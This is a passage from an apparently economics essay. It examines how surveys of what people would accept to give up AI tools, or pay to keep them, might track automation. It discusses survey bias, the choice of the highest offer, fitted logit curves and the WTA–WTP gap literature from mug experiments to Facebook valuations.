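Forecasting automation depends more on the trend in people's prices than on their level, so a bias that never changed might do little harm. Suppose people always state half their true price. If true prices rise from $100 to $150, the survey shows a rise from $50 to $75, and the growth of 50 percent is correct. Now suppose people always state $40 too little. The survey shows a rise from $60 to $110, so the increase of $50 is correct, but the growth appears to be 83 percent. A steady bias is therefore harmless only if the trend is measured in percentages when people understate by a fixed proportion, or in dollars when they understate by a fixed amount.

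Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend their Google Surveys results by arguing that if the bias was similar in both years, the change between them was real. All eight categories rose, which could be because digital goods really improved. It could also be because the way people answered Google Surveys changed between the summers, which would have raised all eight together.

The study's data allow one rough check, which is the closest it comes to measuring a trend both ways. The hypothetical price of social media rose by 57 percent, while the enforced price of Facebook fell by 22 percent. Neither change is precise, and they could both be true, for example if people were moving from Facebook to Instagram.

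The bias also appears to grow with the amount at stake. In the simplest model fitted by Murphy and colleagues, a stated payment of $7.18 corresponds to an actual one of $3.89, and a stated $26.55 to an actual $10.24. If a price rose between those two levels, a survey would show it multiplying by 3.7 when it had actually multiplied by 2.6. Smaller changes are distorted less. If the same equation applied to the Stanford averages, which rose from $98 to $124 between July 2025 and March 2026, the true rise would be 24 percent instead of 27. But the equation describes willingness to pay, and nobody has estimated a comparable one for willingness to accept.

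The bias could also change over the years for other reasons. Someone who started using AI last winter remembers working without it, but in 2035 a young accountant who trained with AI will have to guess what that is like, and she may guess badly in either direction. Respondents may also get chatbots to fill in the survey for them, a problem that Brynjolfsson lists among the reasons survey data are getting worse. Heavy AI users are the most likely to do this, so the survey would lose honest answers from the people whose prices matter most.

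Staff would also have a good reason to exaggerate if managers began to set AI budgets by how much staff said they would need to be paid to give up AI tools. A rise in the amounts they gave would then reflect office politics.

Comparing occupations raises the same difficulty. To find out whether automation follows high asking prices for giving up AI tools, economists would compare occupations such as translators and electricians. If translators, who worry more about AI, answer hypothetical questions differently from electricians, the comparison will be skewed even if each group's bias stays constant over time.

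The best protection would be to run the hypothetical survey every year alongside a small group whose choices have real consequences, and track the gap between their answers. Such a series is feasible, at least for Facebook. Brynjolfsson and his collaborators repeated the enforced Facebook question in eight waves between 2016 and 2024, with about 1,500 people each time.

### Real bids for help from an AI

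Researchers have already had people bid real money to use an AI tool, on a very small scale. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool working on ten box-and-arrow diagrams like those in slide presentations. They made the tool get one, three or five of the ten wrong.

The participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool reproduce each one, using a buyer's version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The researchers drew a random price. A participant who had bid at least that much paid the price, wrote an instruction for the tool and earned $0.50 if the tool reproduced the diagram correctly. Everyone had the same amount of money to bid with.

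People who had seen one error in ten bid 27 cents on average. Those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21. The researchers had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to lower bids more than mistakes on hard ones, but the bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, too close to tell apart.

Bids fell surprisingly little when the demonstration contained more errors. A risk-neutral participant who expected the demonstration's error rate to continue would have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The average bid fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants may have doubted they could write a good instruction however reliable the tool was, or they may have just bid near the middle of the range.

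This matters for automation because a tool must be reliable before it can work unsupervised. Cutting errors from five in ten to one in ten raised the price by less than a third. If people valued AI at work in the same way, a tool could get close to replacing them without much change in what they would need to be paid to give it up.

But a 50-cent diagram task is very different from a job. The participants were buying help they did not have, so the bids measure WTP. They could not earn the reward by drawing the diagram themselves, so the experiment leaves out a worker's main alternative to AI, doing the work by hand. They also had not built up any habits around the tool. The bids suit Anthis and colleagues' purpose well, which was to learn how errors affect people's reliance on AI, but they are almost no help in estimating what workers would need to be paid to go a month without it.

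### What it would take to enforce a month without AI

Facebook is unusually easy to take away because a person typically has one account and a single company can see whether anyone uses it. For a later study of about 40,000 people in 13 countries, Brynjolfsson and his collaborators worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, and checked compliance against actual usage. They offered participants between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month and selected one in 50 to have their choice carried out. Of the roughly 800 people selected, about 400 had chosen to leave, and the payments totalled $20,000. The median price for a month away was $31, with country medians ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

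No company could do the same for AI. An engineer may use Claude Code at work, ChatGPT on her phone and Gemini in a browser, with a different account for each or none. Her employer can block Claude Code and see whether she tries to use it, but can't control what she uses on her phone. Researchers could ask participants to install monitoring software on all their devices, but some would refuse, and the rest could still borrow a spouse's laptop or ask a colleague to run a prompt.

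The chance to cheat can lower the amount a worker would accept to give up AI. Suppose she would want $60 to go without it completely, but expects to get half the benefit by using it in secret. She should accept any offer above $30, or a little more if she dislikes lying. The researchers would record a low WTA and might conclude that AI was not worth much to her.

Honest people, by contrast, could break the agreement by accident, because AI is now built into search results, email programs, office software and phone keyboards. If one AI summary at the top of a search page could cost them the payment, careful respondents would ask for more or turn the offer down. Researchers would need a short, exact list of which tools count, such as chatbots and coding agents but not spelling correction. To measure a trend, they would have to keep the same list for years, even as companies built AI into more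 of the permitted programs.

At work, the employer also has to agree before a worker can give up AI. The payments would be small under METR's proposal to take AI away with some probability. If METR had picked one in 50 of its 349 respondents, it would have paid about seven people, and even at $3,000 each the total would have been $21,000. But in the earlier illustration, a month without AI cost the engineer's employer $12,300, so seven engineers like her would cost their employers $86,100. The employers who rely most on AI would be the most likely to refuse, so the study would lose their workers, who would probably ask for the most money. Paying people to give up AI is simpler outside work, and researchers did so in a 2026 deactivation experiment.

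A cheaper method is to enforce an offer for giving up something else and compare AI tools with it, so that nobody has to check whether people have stopped using the tools. Brynjolfsson and his collaborators used best–worst scaling to compare Facebook with ten other things, including Google Search and meeting friends in person. They then converted the comparisons into dollars using the price from an enforced offer to give up Facebook. AI tools could be added to the same list. If people found losing them about as bad as losing Facebook, the tools would be worth around $31 a month.

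Brynjolfsson's slides describe best–worst scaling as free of hypothetical bias, which seems too generous. People who rank losses don't actually give anything up, so someone who likes to think of himself as independent may rank AI lower than he would if he were about to lose it. The 2019 paper claimed more modestly that the method may reduce or remove the bias, at least in the order of the goods. The conversion also depends heavily on one product, Facebook. If Facebook went out of fashion and its price halved, AI would have to look twice as valuable relative to it to keep the same price, and any error in the Facebook figure would carry over to the AI figure.

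## From yes-or-no answers to a price

In March 2026, each of the 1,908 AI users in the Stanford sample received one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. About 270 people answered each offer. They could only accept or refuse, so the economists used the share who refused each amount to estimate the lowest payment people would accept. The estimated median was $11.48 and the mean was $124.50. The median is fairly reliable, but the mean depends heavily on the highest amount offered.

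### Adding up the refusals

Suppose three users would need at least $1, $2 and $6 to give up AI, a mean of $3. Adding up the share of users who require each successive dollar gives the same answer. All three require the first dollar, two require the second, and one requires the third through sixth, so the sum is 1 + 2/3 + (4 × 1/3) = 3. The mean is therefore the area under a curve showing the share of people who refuse at each price, and a yes-or-no survey measures a few points on that curve.

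Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* gives the points for an earlier wave of the Stanford survey. The last column of the table comes from joining these points with straight lines and assuming that everyone would refuse $0.

| Offer | Share who refused it | Added to the mean since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
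| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The total is about $98, which is the published mean for July 2025. Collis dates the survey to the end of 2024, but the shares almost certainly come from the July 2025 wave, because they reproduce its mean and very nearly its median. Half of the $98 comes from the last row, where a few dozen people turned down $400. The median depends on the people near $3 and barely on the answers to the $150 and $400 offers.

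### The fitted curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a smooth curve instead of straight lines. They assume that the share of people who accept an offer of *p* dollars follows a logit formula:

*Share accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p))*

Here *a* sets how willing people are to accept in general, and *b* sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The formula uses the logarithm of the offer because doubling it from $1 to $2 probably matters about as much to people as doubling it from $100 to $200, and much more than raising it from $100 to $101.

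Half of the users accept when *a* + *b* ln *p* is zero, so the median is e^(−a/b). With *m* for the median, the share still refusing at any offer is:

*Share refusing = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)*

The mean is the area under this second curve from $0 to $500, the highest offer. The paper does not print *a* and *b*, but only one value of *b*, about 0.41, produces both a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50. That is a very flat curve. Doubling the offer raises the odds that someone accepts by only a third. (The regressions in the paper's appendix imply nearly the same slope.)

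| Survey | Users | Median | Mean | Yearly total for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 502 | $0.52 | | |
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $3.39 | $98.00 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $11.48 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | 2,000 | | slightly lower than in March | $183 billion |

The paper gives two different medians for July 2025. The median is $3.40 in the abstract and $3.39 in the table of results, but the text twice gives $2.27 and reports a rise of about fivefold. The $2.27 is probably left over from an earlier calculation, since Collis's shares imply a median of about $3.50. The median therefore rose a little more than threefold by March 2026.

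### From one user to the whole country

Each yearly total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. The number of users comes from a separate survey of how many Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, so the totals leave out anyone older.

One survey result produced three totals because the user counts differed. Collis multiplied the same $98 by 82.3 million users and got $97 billion, which he and Brynjolfsson presented as the surplus for 2024 in a newspaper column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives $112 billion for 2025, based on 95 million users, and the paper itself gives $116 billion, based on 98.78 million. The $116 billion total is a fifth higher than the $97 billion total, but the difference comes entirely from the user count and is not evidence that each user values AI more.

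Between March and July 2026 the total rose again, to $183 billion, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average valuation fell slightly. All of the growth came from new users, of whom there must have been at least 7 million. These new users might also explain the lower average. If 115 people value AI at $125 on average, and 7 newcomers who have barely tried it value it at $40, the average falls to about $120 even though nobody values AI less than before. The total is therefore close to useless as a sign of automation, and the average is hard to interpret while the group of users keeps changing.

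### How the top offer decides the mean

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that stopping at $500 makes their estimate conservative, because some people would want more. Extending the same fitted curve to higher caps shows how much depends on that choice:

| Curve cut off at | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $11.48 |
| $500 | $124.50 | $11.48 |
| $1,000 | $202 | $11.48 |
| $2,000 | $322 | $11.48 |

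Without a cap, the fitted curve gives an infinite mean, as it does whenever *b* is 1 or less. Each time the offer doubles, the share still refusing falls by only about a quarter, while the range of dollars to add up doubles, so each new range adds more to the mean than the one before.

Economists who use such questions to value nature and other things without a market know the problem well. Parsons and Myers (2016), who studied what people would pay to protect an endangered shorebird, found that the choice of highest offer "nearly dictates outcomes". Kerr, in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, tried curves of different shapes on the same kind of data. The median hardly changed, but estimates of the mean diverged widely. ("Dichotomous choice" is the technical name for a yes-or-no offer.)

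Ready and Hu (1995) showed in *Statistical Approaches to the Fat Tail Problem for Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* that capping the curve at least gives a lower bound on the true mean, while estimates that go beyond the highest offer tend to be highly variable.

But the Stanford curve may be too high even below the cap. It implies that 17.5 percent of users would refuse $500, but only 12 percent did. About 270 people answered that offer, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of about 4 percentage points, but probably not one of 5.5. If the curve is right at $200 and its error grows steadily up to $500, the mean is about $8 too high. That is small compared with the effect of the cap, but it means $124.50 is not strictly a lower bound.

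The cap causes a more serious problem for the trend. The highest offer in Collis's data was $400, and the mean of $98 can be reproduced only by ending the calculation there. The March 2026 calculation goes up to $500. Extending the earlier one to $500 would add $12 to $18 to its mean, depending on whether one extends the observed refusals or the fitted curve. With the same cap, the mean rose from between $110 and $116 to $124.50, an increase of 7 to 13 percent instead of the published 27 percent. With samples of this size, a 7 percent rise could easily be chance.

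### Who became more attached to AI

The median rose by more than chance can explain. Rough 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the two fitted curves, are about $2 to $5 for July 2025 and $9 to $15 for March 2026. The cap does not affect these figures.

Comparing the two curves shows how the median could triple while the mean hardly moved. The July 2025 column comes from fitting the same logit formula to Collis's shares.

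| Offer | Refusing, July 2025 (fitted) | Refusing, March 2026 (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60% | 73% |
| $10 | 42% | 51% |
| $20 | 37% | 44% |
| $50 | 31% | 35% |
| $100 | 26% | 29% |
| $200 | 22% | 24% |
| $500 | 18% | 18% |

Almost all the change was at the low end of the price range. In July 2025, 40 percent of users would have given up AI for a month for a dollar, and by March 2026 only 27 percent would. The share who wanted more than $500 did not change. So the people who cared least about AI became somewhat more attached to it, but attachment seems not to have changed among those who cared most.

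This limits how useful these figures are as an early sign of automation. If AI were taking over a growing share of some people's work, we would expect their prices to rise at the top of the range. The survey found no sign of such a rise, but it can't rule one out, because a programmer whose price went from $600 to $3,000 would have refused every offer in both years.

### What goes with a high price

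Brynjolfsson and colleagues added personal characteristics to the logit formula to find out who values AI most. The strongest predictor was how often people use AI. Regular users had a median price $36.90 higher than infrequent users, with other characteristics held constant. Using AI for work added $9.10, and having a paid subscription added $2.90. Men wanted $9.40 more than women, and Asian respondents wanted $19.40 more than white respondents. Older people wanted somewhat more than younger people.

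Using AI for work made people 5.8 percentage points less likely to accept any given offer to give up AI. Doubling an offer makes people 5.8 points more likely to accept it, so a worker who uses AI on the job needs about twice as much as an otherwise similar person who uses it only at home. That is a modest difference if the price is supposed to reflect how much of someone's job AI is doing.

The small subscription effect probably understates how much subscribers benefit from AI, because a subscriber who gives up the tool also saves the fee.

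People who used AI for technical help, practical guidance, finding information or self-expression asked for more money to give it up. Using it for writing or for making images or videos made no clear difference, and neither did having a college degree, the number of tools people used, or which of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude they preferred. The lack of a clear difference between tools fits *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of card payments by 174 million American consumers. It found that people increasingly treat AI services as close substitutes, and that those who pay for one often switch when a rival releases a new model.

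The card data also suggest that the Stanford sample may not be representative. Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9 percent of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. In the Stanford survey, 25.5 percent of users had a paid subscription, which would be about 14 percent of all adults, since 56 percent of adults use AI. Employers pay for some of these subscriptions, which wouldn't show up on a consumer's card. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people who answer online surveys use AI more heavily than most. If so, the true median is probably below $11.

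Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users about the two characteristics that would matter most for automation: whether they expected to lose their job to new technology, and what share of their work AI had supported in the past week. The average share was about 20 percent, and 12 percent of respondents said it was more than half. But the economists left both answers out of all three regressions they report, so the appendix has no coefficient for either.

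It is unknown whether people who fear for their jobs want more money to give up AI, or whether the price rises with the share of work that AI supports. The economists could check both with the data they already have. A link between price and share of work would be more informative than a link between price and fear, because people's fears might come from the news, while the share of work is at least a report of what they did last week.

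### AI next to coffee and bananas

It is hard to know whether $11 a month is a lot without a comparison. In surveys of about 33,000 people in December 2024 and March 2025, Brynjolfsson and his collaborators asked the same kind of question about hundreds of goods and services. The median for ChatGPT was $25 a month, about the same as for eating bananas or going to the museum. Electricity and running water ranked highest, and a presentation of the same surveys lists $506 for a computer and $1,245 for a smartphone. Of 250 items, 203 had a median between $1 and $100. Cigarettes had one of the lowest medians but a high mean, because most people don't smoke and those who do would want a lot to stop.

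The $25 for ChatGPT alone is hard to reconcile with the $0.52 that the Stanford group found for all AI tools together in December 2024. People should need at least as much money to give up every AI tool as to give up one. The surveys may have used different samples and surrounding questions, and Brynjolfsson calls the findings from the larger surveys very preliminary. But estimates from two surveys by the same group differ by a factor of almost fifty, so no single dollar figure deserves much confidence.

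Comparisons with other products may be more useful for judging a trend. In July 2026 the Stanford group asked users about AI and everyday products in the same survey wave, including whether they would give up coffee for a month. Coffee changes little from year to year, so it can serve as a control. Suppose the median price for AI rises from $10 to $15 over two years while the median for coffee rises from $20 to $30. Shop prices may have risen, or the survey may have begun to attract people who ask for more. Either way, AI has not become more valuable relative to coffee, and a report that its price had risen by half would be misleading.

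### Which number to track

An indicator of automation should not use the mean price. A few dozen people can account for half of it, and it changes whenever researchers change the top offer. In their 2019 study of Facebook and other digital goods, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that a small fraction of people with extreme valuations can unduly influence everything except the median.

The median, however, can miss a large change among a minority of users. If AI were about to take over the work of one user in ten, and those users' prices rose from $500 to $5,000, the median for all users would not change. The best remedy is to compute a separate median for each occupation, so that a change among translators, for example, would be visible. But this requires large samples. With a curve as flat as the Stanford one, a survey would need about 5,000 users from an occupation in each wave to have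 a 50 percent chance of detecting a 27 percent rise in its median. The number would be smaller if prices varied less within an occupation than among the public, which seems likely.

Researchers should report the median along with the share of people who refuse a fixed high offer. They can calculate that share without fitting a curve, and it would show changes among the people who value the tools most, which the median misses. For workers, the offer should probably be a share of pay, such as a quarter of a month's salary. Researchers would have to keep the offers the same in every wave, which the Stanford group apparently did not do between 2025 and 2026.

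Ideally, researchers would also ask the same people each time. Otherwise, the median price among translators who use AI might rise only because the least interested of them had stopped using it, even if no individual translator's price had changed.

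## Why people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay for it

Even if the same translators answered in every wave, their figures would depend on whether researchers asked what they would accept to lose AI or what they would pay to keep it. The Stanford economists asked what users would accept to lose AI for a month. If they had asked what users would pay to keep it, the answers would probably have been a good deal lower. The New York Fed's two figures for AI training differ in this way. They come from different people, but a similar gap appears when chance alone decides who owns something.

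Some economists think the gap reflects what people really value, and others think it is mostly a mistake in how they answer. For forecasting automation, the cause matters less than whether the gap stays the same size, and there is good reason to doubt that it does for AI tools.

### What the standard theory allows

Suppose a shop sells mugs for $6. Nobody has a reason to pay a neighbour more than $6 for hers, and she has no reason to refuse $6.50, since she could buy another and keep 50 cents. So the most a buyer would pay and the least she would accept should both be no more than about $6, however fond of the mug either of them is.

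When no shop sells a replacement, the price a person asks to give up a thing can differ from the price they would pay for it, because a person who sells ends up with more money than a person who buys. Robert Willig showed in 1976 that the difference is negligible when the sums are small compared with income. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that it can be very large when the good has no substitute.

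A simple model gives both results. Suppose a worker has $3,000 a month, and her well-being is:

*Well-being = b − 3,000/m*

Here *m* is the money she has left to spend, and *b* is what the good adds while she has it (without it, *b* is zero). Each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Going from $1,500 to $3,000 raises her well-being by 1, and going from $3,000 to $6,000 raises it by only a half. The most she would pay is the sum whose loss exactly cancels *b*, and the least she would accept is the sum whose gain makes up for losing *b*:

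*WTP = 3,000 × b/(1 + b)*

*WTA = 3,000 × b/(1 − b)*

| What the good adds (*b*) | Most she would pay | Least she would accept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $59 | $61 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | $500 | $750 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 3 |
| 0.8 | $1,333 | $12,000 | 9 |
| 1 | $1,500 | no sum is enough | |

In the last row she can't pay more than she has, and no amount of money can raise her well-being by as much as the good does. But if a shop sold a perfect replacement for $60, neither price would exceed $60 in any row.

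By this model, the median user in the Stanford study, who would take $11.48 to go a month without AI, should be willing to pay about $11.39 to keep it. METR's median respondent, who wanted 29 percent of a month's salary, should be willing to pay about 18 percent. These numbers depend on the formula chosen for well-being, but under any reasonable formula the gap is tiny for the first person and noticeable for the second.

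The model also suggests that the gap should be narrow for a single chatbot, which has close replacements, and wider when researchers ask about all AI tools at once.

### Mugs and tokens

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) provide the best-known evidence that real gaps are much larger than this, in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They began by having 44 economics students at Cornell University trade tokens in a market. Each student learned how much cash the experimenters would give her for a token, and the amount varied by student. Students who owned tokens marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. Over three rounds the students made 33 trades, exactly as many as the theory predicted.

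Then the experimenters gave a Cornell coffee mug, which cost $6 at the bookstore, to every other student. The rules were almost the same as before, and one of the four mug rounds would count for real. Since only the seating decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold to students who valued them more. Instead, the students made between one and four trades in each round. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The gap did not narrow over the four rounds.

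Some early readers suspected that students were trying to push the market price up or down. So Kahneman and colleagues ran the experiment again with 59 students and a price drawn at random, which nobody could influence. The median owner wanted $5.75, and the median buyer would pay $2.25.

Another experiment, with 77 students, separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to spend. Besides sellers and buyers, it included choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both could go home with either a mug or the money. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, only slightly more than the $2.87 that buyers offered. Most of the gap therefore came from people not wanting to give up what they had.

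People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which is called the endowment effect. Kahneman and colleagues explained it by loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Jack Knetsch had found the endowment effect earlier, without using money. In a class given mugs, 89 percent kept them rather than swap for a chocolate bar. In a class given chocolate bars, only 10 percent swapped for a mug. When a third class could choose either one, 56 percent took the mug.

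Kahneman and colleagues expected the effect to be weak or absent for goods that people hold to resell, and almost certain for goods that people use and cannot easily replace. A worker's AI tools are of the second kind. She doesn't own them the way a student owns a mug, and the effect seemed weaker in pilot experiments where people received only a right to get something later. But Kahneman and colleagues also thought that people often judge gains and losses against the expectation that present arrangements, even informal ones, will continue. An engineer who expects to have her coding assistant on Monday would feel its absence as a loss, whoever pays for it.

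### How large the gap is for different goods

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, gathered 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates and hunting permits to nuclear waste sites and sandwiches contaminated with bacteria. For each experiment, they divided the mean willingness to accept (WTA) by the mean willingness to pay (WTP).

| Type of good | Average ratio of WTA to WTP | Experiments |
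|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 25 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |
| All goods | 7.17 | 201 |

A few extreme experiments raise these averages, and the median ratio was only 2.60. (Horowitz and McConnell left out one experiment on salmonella, where the ratio was 2,858.) The gap is still clearly larger for goods that are less like the things people buy in shops.

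The review gives little support to the standard theory. In the model above, the ratio rises as the good becomes more valuable, but among the studies it fell by about one point for each extra $200 that people were willing to pay, in 1983 dollars. This compares very different goods, so it is not a clean test.

The gap also persisted under better methods. Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference between real and hypothetical offers, and the ratios were higher when the question was incentive-compatible. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, agreed that ordinary private goods have smaller gaps and that hypothetical questions do not fully explain the disparity. Their average ratio was 3.28 overall and 6.23 for environmental goods. They used the logarithm of the ratio, which gives extreme studies less influence and may partly explain why their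 average was lower than Horowitz and McConnell's 7.17. But they found a significantly smaller gap on incentive-compatible questions, the opposite of Horowitz and McConnell's result. If the Stanford group began to enforce its offers, it could not predict from past studies which way the gap would move.

Experience seems to narrow the gap. Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller gaps among people who had valued the good in real markets or in repeated trials, and the economist John List found that market experience also shrank the gap among people trading sports memorabilia. Horowitz and McConnell had been less convinced, because the strongest evidence they found of a shrinking gap came from five experiments with about 60 people in total. The gap also often stayed large even where it shrank.

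AI tools are hard to place in the table. They are private goods, but most users have never paid for one, and hardly anyone has sold a month's access. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* describes Kolstad and Guzman's theory that the gap arises because finding out what an unfamiliar good is worth takes effort. If that is right, the gap for AI tools should narrow as people get used to them. But people also come to think of a tool they are used to as theirs, which should widen the gap. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

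### Whether the gap is a misunderstanding

In *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler suspected that many participants had misunderstood the procedure. A person who treats the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak question as haggling will ask high as a seller and bid low as a buyer, and the result will look like an endowment effect. So they used every safeguard earlier experimenters had thought important, including anonymous answers, thorough training and practice rounds for real money. With these in place, they found no significant gap for mugs.

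The gap had persisted in the practice rounds, which used lotteries. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed this out and repeated the experiment. They again found no gap for mugs and a persistent gap for lotteries, and concluded that the matter was more complicated than some people had supposed.

Plott and Zeiler replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010) that they had meant the lotteries only as training and that one sentence in their abstract should have made this clear. They also argued that the lottery answers were unreliable. Some of the practice "lotteries" paid a fixed sum, so only one or two answers made sense. On average, about 23 percent of participants in the repeat experiment gave some other answer, compared with 3.4 percent in the original. For a lottery that always paid 20 pence, the share was 28 percent.

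In the repeat experiment's lotteries with uncertain prizes, 7.3 percent of the sellers' answers were at or above the top prize, compared with 3.8 percent of the buyers'. Among the buyers' answers, 14 percent were at or below the bottom prize, compared with 1.8 percent of the sellers'. Plott and Zeiler conjectured that the question itself changes what people expect, with sellers picturing a win and buyers picturing a loss.

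Something similar could happen with AI, because the value of a month's access is uncertain. A consultant might have two urgent reports to write next month, or none. She may think of the reports if someone offers her money to go without AI, and of a quiet month if someone asks her to pay for it. The mug experiments could not show this, since a mug is worth about the same every month.

Later work suggests that the gap is hard to get rid of. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, followed Plott and Zeiler's procedure, including the training, and still found a gap for mugs as well as lotteries.

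Surveys about AI will show a gap either way, because online respondents don't get paid practice before they are asked about a month without ChatGPT. But the dispute affects how to read the price. Suppose a user wants $60 to give up AI and would pay $25 to keep it. If Kahneman and colleagues are right, she would be $60 worse off without it. If Plott and Zeiler are right, at least one of her figures is wrong, and $60 may be too high.

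### Whether one price predicts the other

*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) compared WTA and WTP among 4,000 American adults, who valued lotteries with real money at stake. On average, participants asked for more than they would pay, as usual. But a person's WTA barely predicted their WTP, so researchers can't ask one question and convert the answer by assuming that everyone's WTA is about two and a half times their WTP.

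In an earlier version with 3,000 adults, Chapman and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the two prices. The correlation was between 0.15 and 0.2 among published experiments with university students, and 0.24 and 0.35 in the two studies that Horowitz and McConnell cite. Careless answers could make a correlation this low, but they would not be stable over time, and Chapman and colleagues found that the same people's answers for each price were fairly stable. If Kahneman and colleagues' explanation were right, we would also expect the people most averse to losses to have the largest gaps, but they did not.

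Both prices were closely related to people's attitudes to risk, but to different measures of them. This could distort comparisons between occupations. If accountants were more cautious than salespeople in a way that raised WTA but not WTP, they would ask for more to give up AI even if the tools did the same share of the work in both jobs. A forecaster who ranked occupations by WTA would then place accountants too high.

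This result is consistent with the earlier finding that two methods ranked digital goods in mostly the same order. That finding compared goods, each averaged over many people, and almost anyone would miss a search engine more than a music service. Comparisons between people are much noisier, and measuring automation requires comparing groups of people. The two prices may also be more closely related for a familiar tool than for a lottery, but nobody has tested this for AI.

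### A dollar or fifty-nine

The gap can be far larger for products that people are used to getting free. *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?* (Sunstein, 2018) reports a pilot experiment in which the median person would pay $1 for a month of Facebook and would want $59 to go a month without it. Under the simple model above, a person with $3,000 a month who would accept $59 should be willing to pay about $57.

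Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, calls this gap a "superendowment effect", but he doesn't think ownership explains all of it. He suggests that many of the people who offered a dollar or less were protesting at paying for something that had always been free. A national survey that also covered Twitter, YouTube and Instagram again found a very large gap. In *Valuing Facebook* (2019), he adds that the amounts people ask for may be a protest too, and may greatly overstate how much social media affects their lives.

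He also suggests that social media may be "Wasting Time Goods", which people spend hours on but would pay little or nothing for after some thought. If so, the $1 is closer to its true value than the $59.

It isn't clear which interpretation fits AI. People who use a free chatbot to pass the evening might answer much as Facebook users did, but many users already pay for a subscription. Workers have a different reason to object to paying. An engineer asked how much of her own money she would spend to keep a coding assistant may well answer zero because she thinks her employer should pay for her tools, and she would give the same answer even if the assistant did nine tenths of her job.

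### From a novelty to standard equipment

When few people had used a chatbot, researchers could sensibly ask what someone would pay to get one. Now that more than half of American adults use AI, it makes more sense to ask what they would accept to give it up. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure of Positive and Negative Changes* gives the general rule that the choice of question depends on whether people take the state before or after a change as their reference.

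Researchers who follow this rule from year to year will record a jump in price when they switch questions. The New York Fed's figures for AI training, which are 11.4 percent of salary to get it and 24.2 percent to lose it, show how large the jump could be. Suppose the share of workers with training rises from 20 to 80 percent, and the newly trained answer as the already trained do now. The average would rise from 14 percent of salary to about 22 percent, a 55 percent increase, even though the training had not improved.

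The Stanford group has avoided this problem by asking AI users the same kind of question in every wave. Its figures could still rise if users came to feel more strongly that the tools were theirs. In experiments by Kahneman and colleagues, students valued mugs more within minutes of getting them, which gives some reason to think this feeling develops quickly. If so, the effect should appear when a person starts using AI and then stay about the same. But the feeling could take longer to develop with AI, because an office worker may treat an AI assistant as an experiment for a year before she comes to expect it, while a student who receives a mug knows at once that it is hers.

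Asking both questions in every survey wave would help tell these possibilities apart. The survey would ask a random half of users whether they would accept a payment to give up AI for a month, and the other half whether they would pay a given sum to keep it for the month if access were about to end. The medians in the table are invented.

| | Would pay to keep AI | Would accept to give it up |
|---|---|---|
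| First wave | $10 | $20 |
| Second wave, if AI became half as useful again | $15 | $30 |
| Second wave, if people only came to see AI as standard equipment | $10 | $30 |
| Second wave, if people only came to think employers should pay for it | $4 | $20 |

Researchers who asked only the second question would see a rise from $20 to $30 in both of the middle cases. If they asked both questions, they could see that AI had become more useful in only one of them.

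The gap between WTA and WTP is harder to interpret for the people who need AI most. In the model, when the benefit of a good rises from 0.2 to 0.5, WTP doubles from $500 to $1,000 while WTA quadruples from $750 to $3,000, so the gap widens even though nothing about ownership has changed. A widening gap among translators, for example, could mean that AI had become standard equipment or that it had become nearly indispensable. WTP is the better guide in that case because it rises only if the tools have become more useful, although a worker's budget limits how high it can go.

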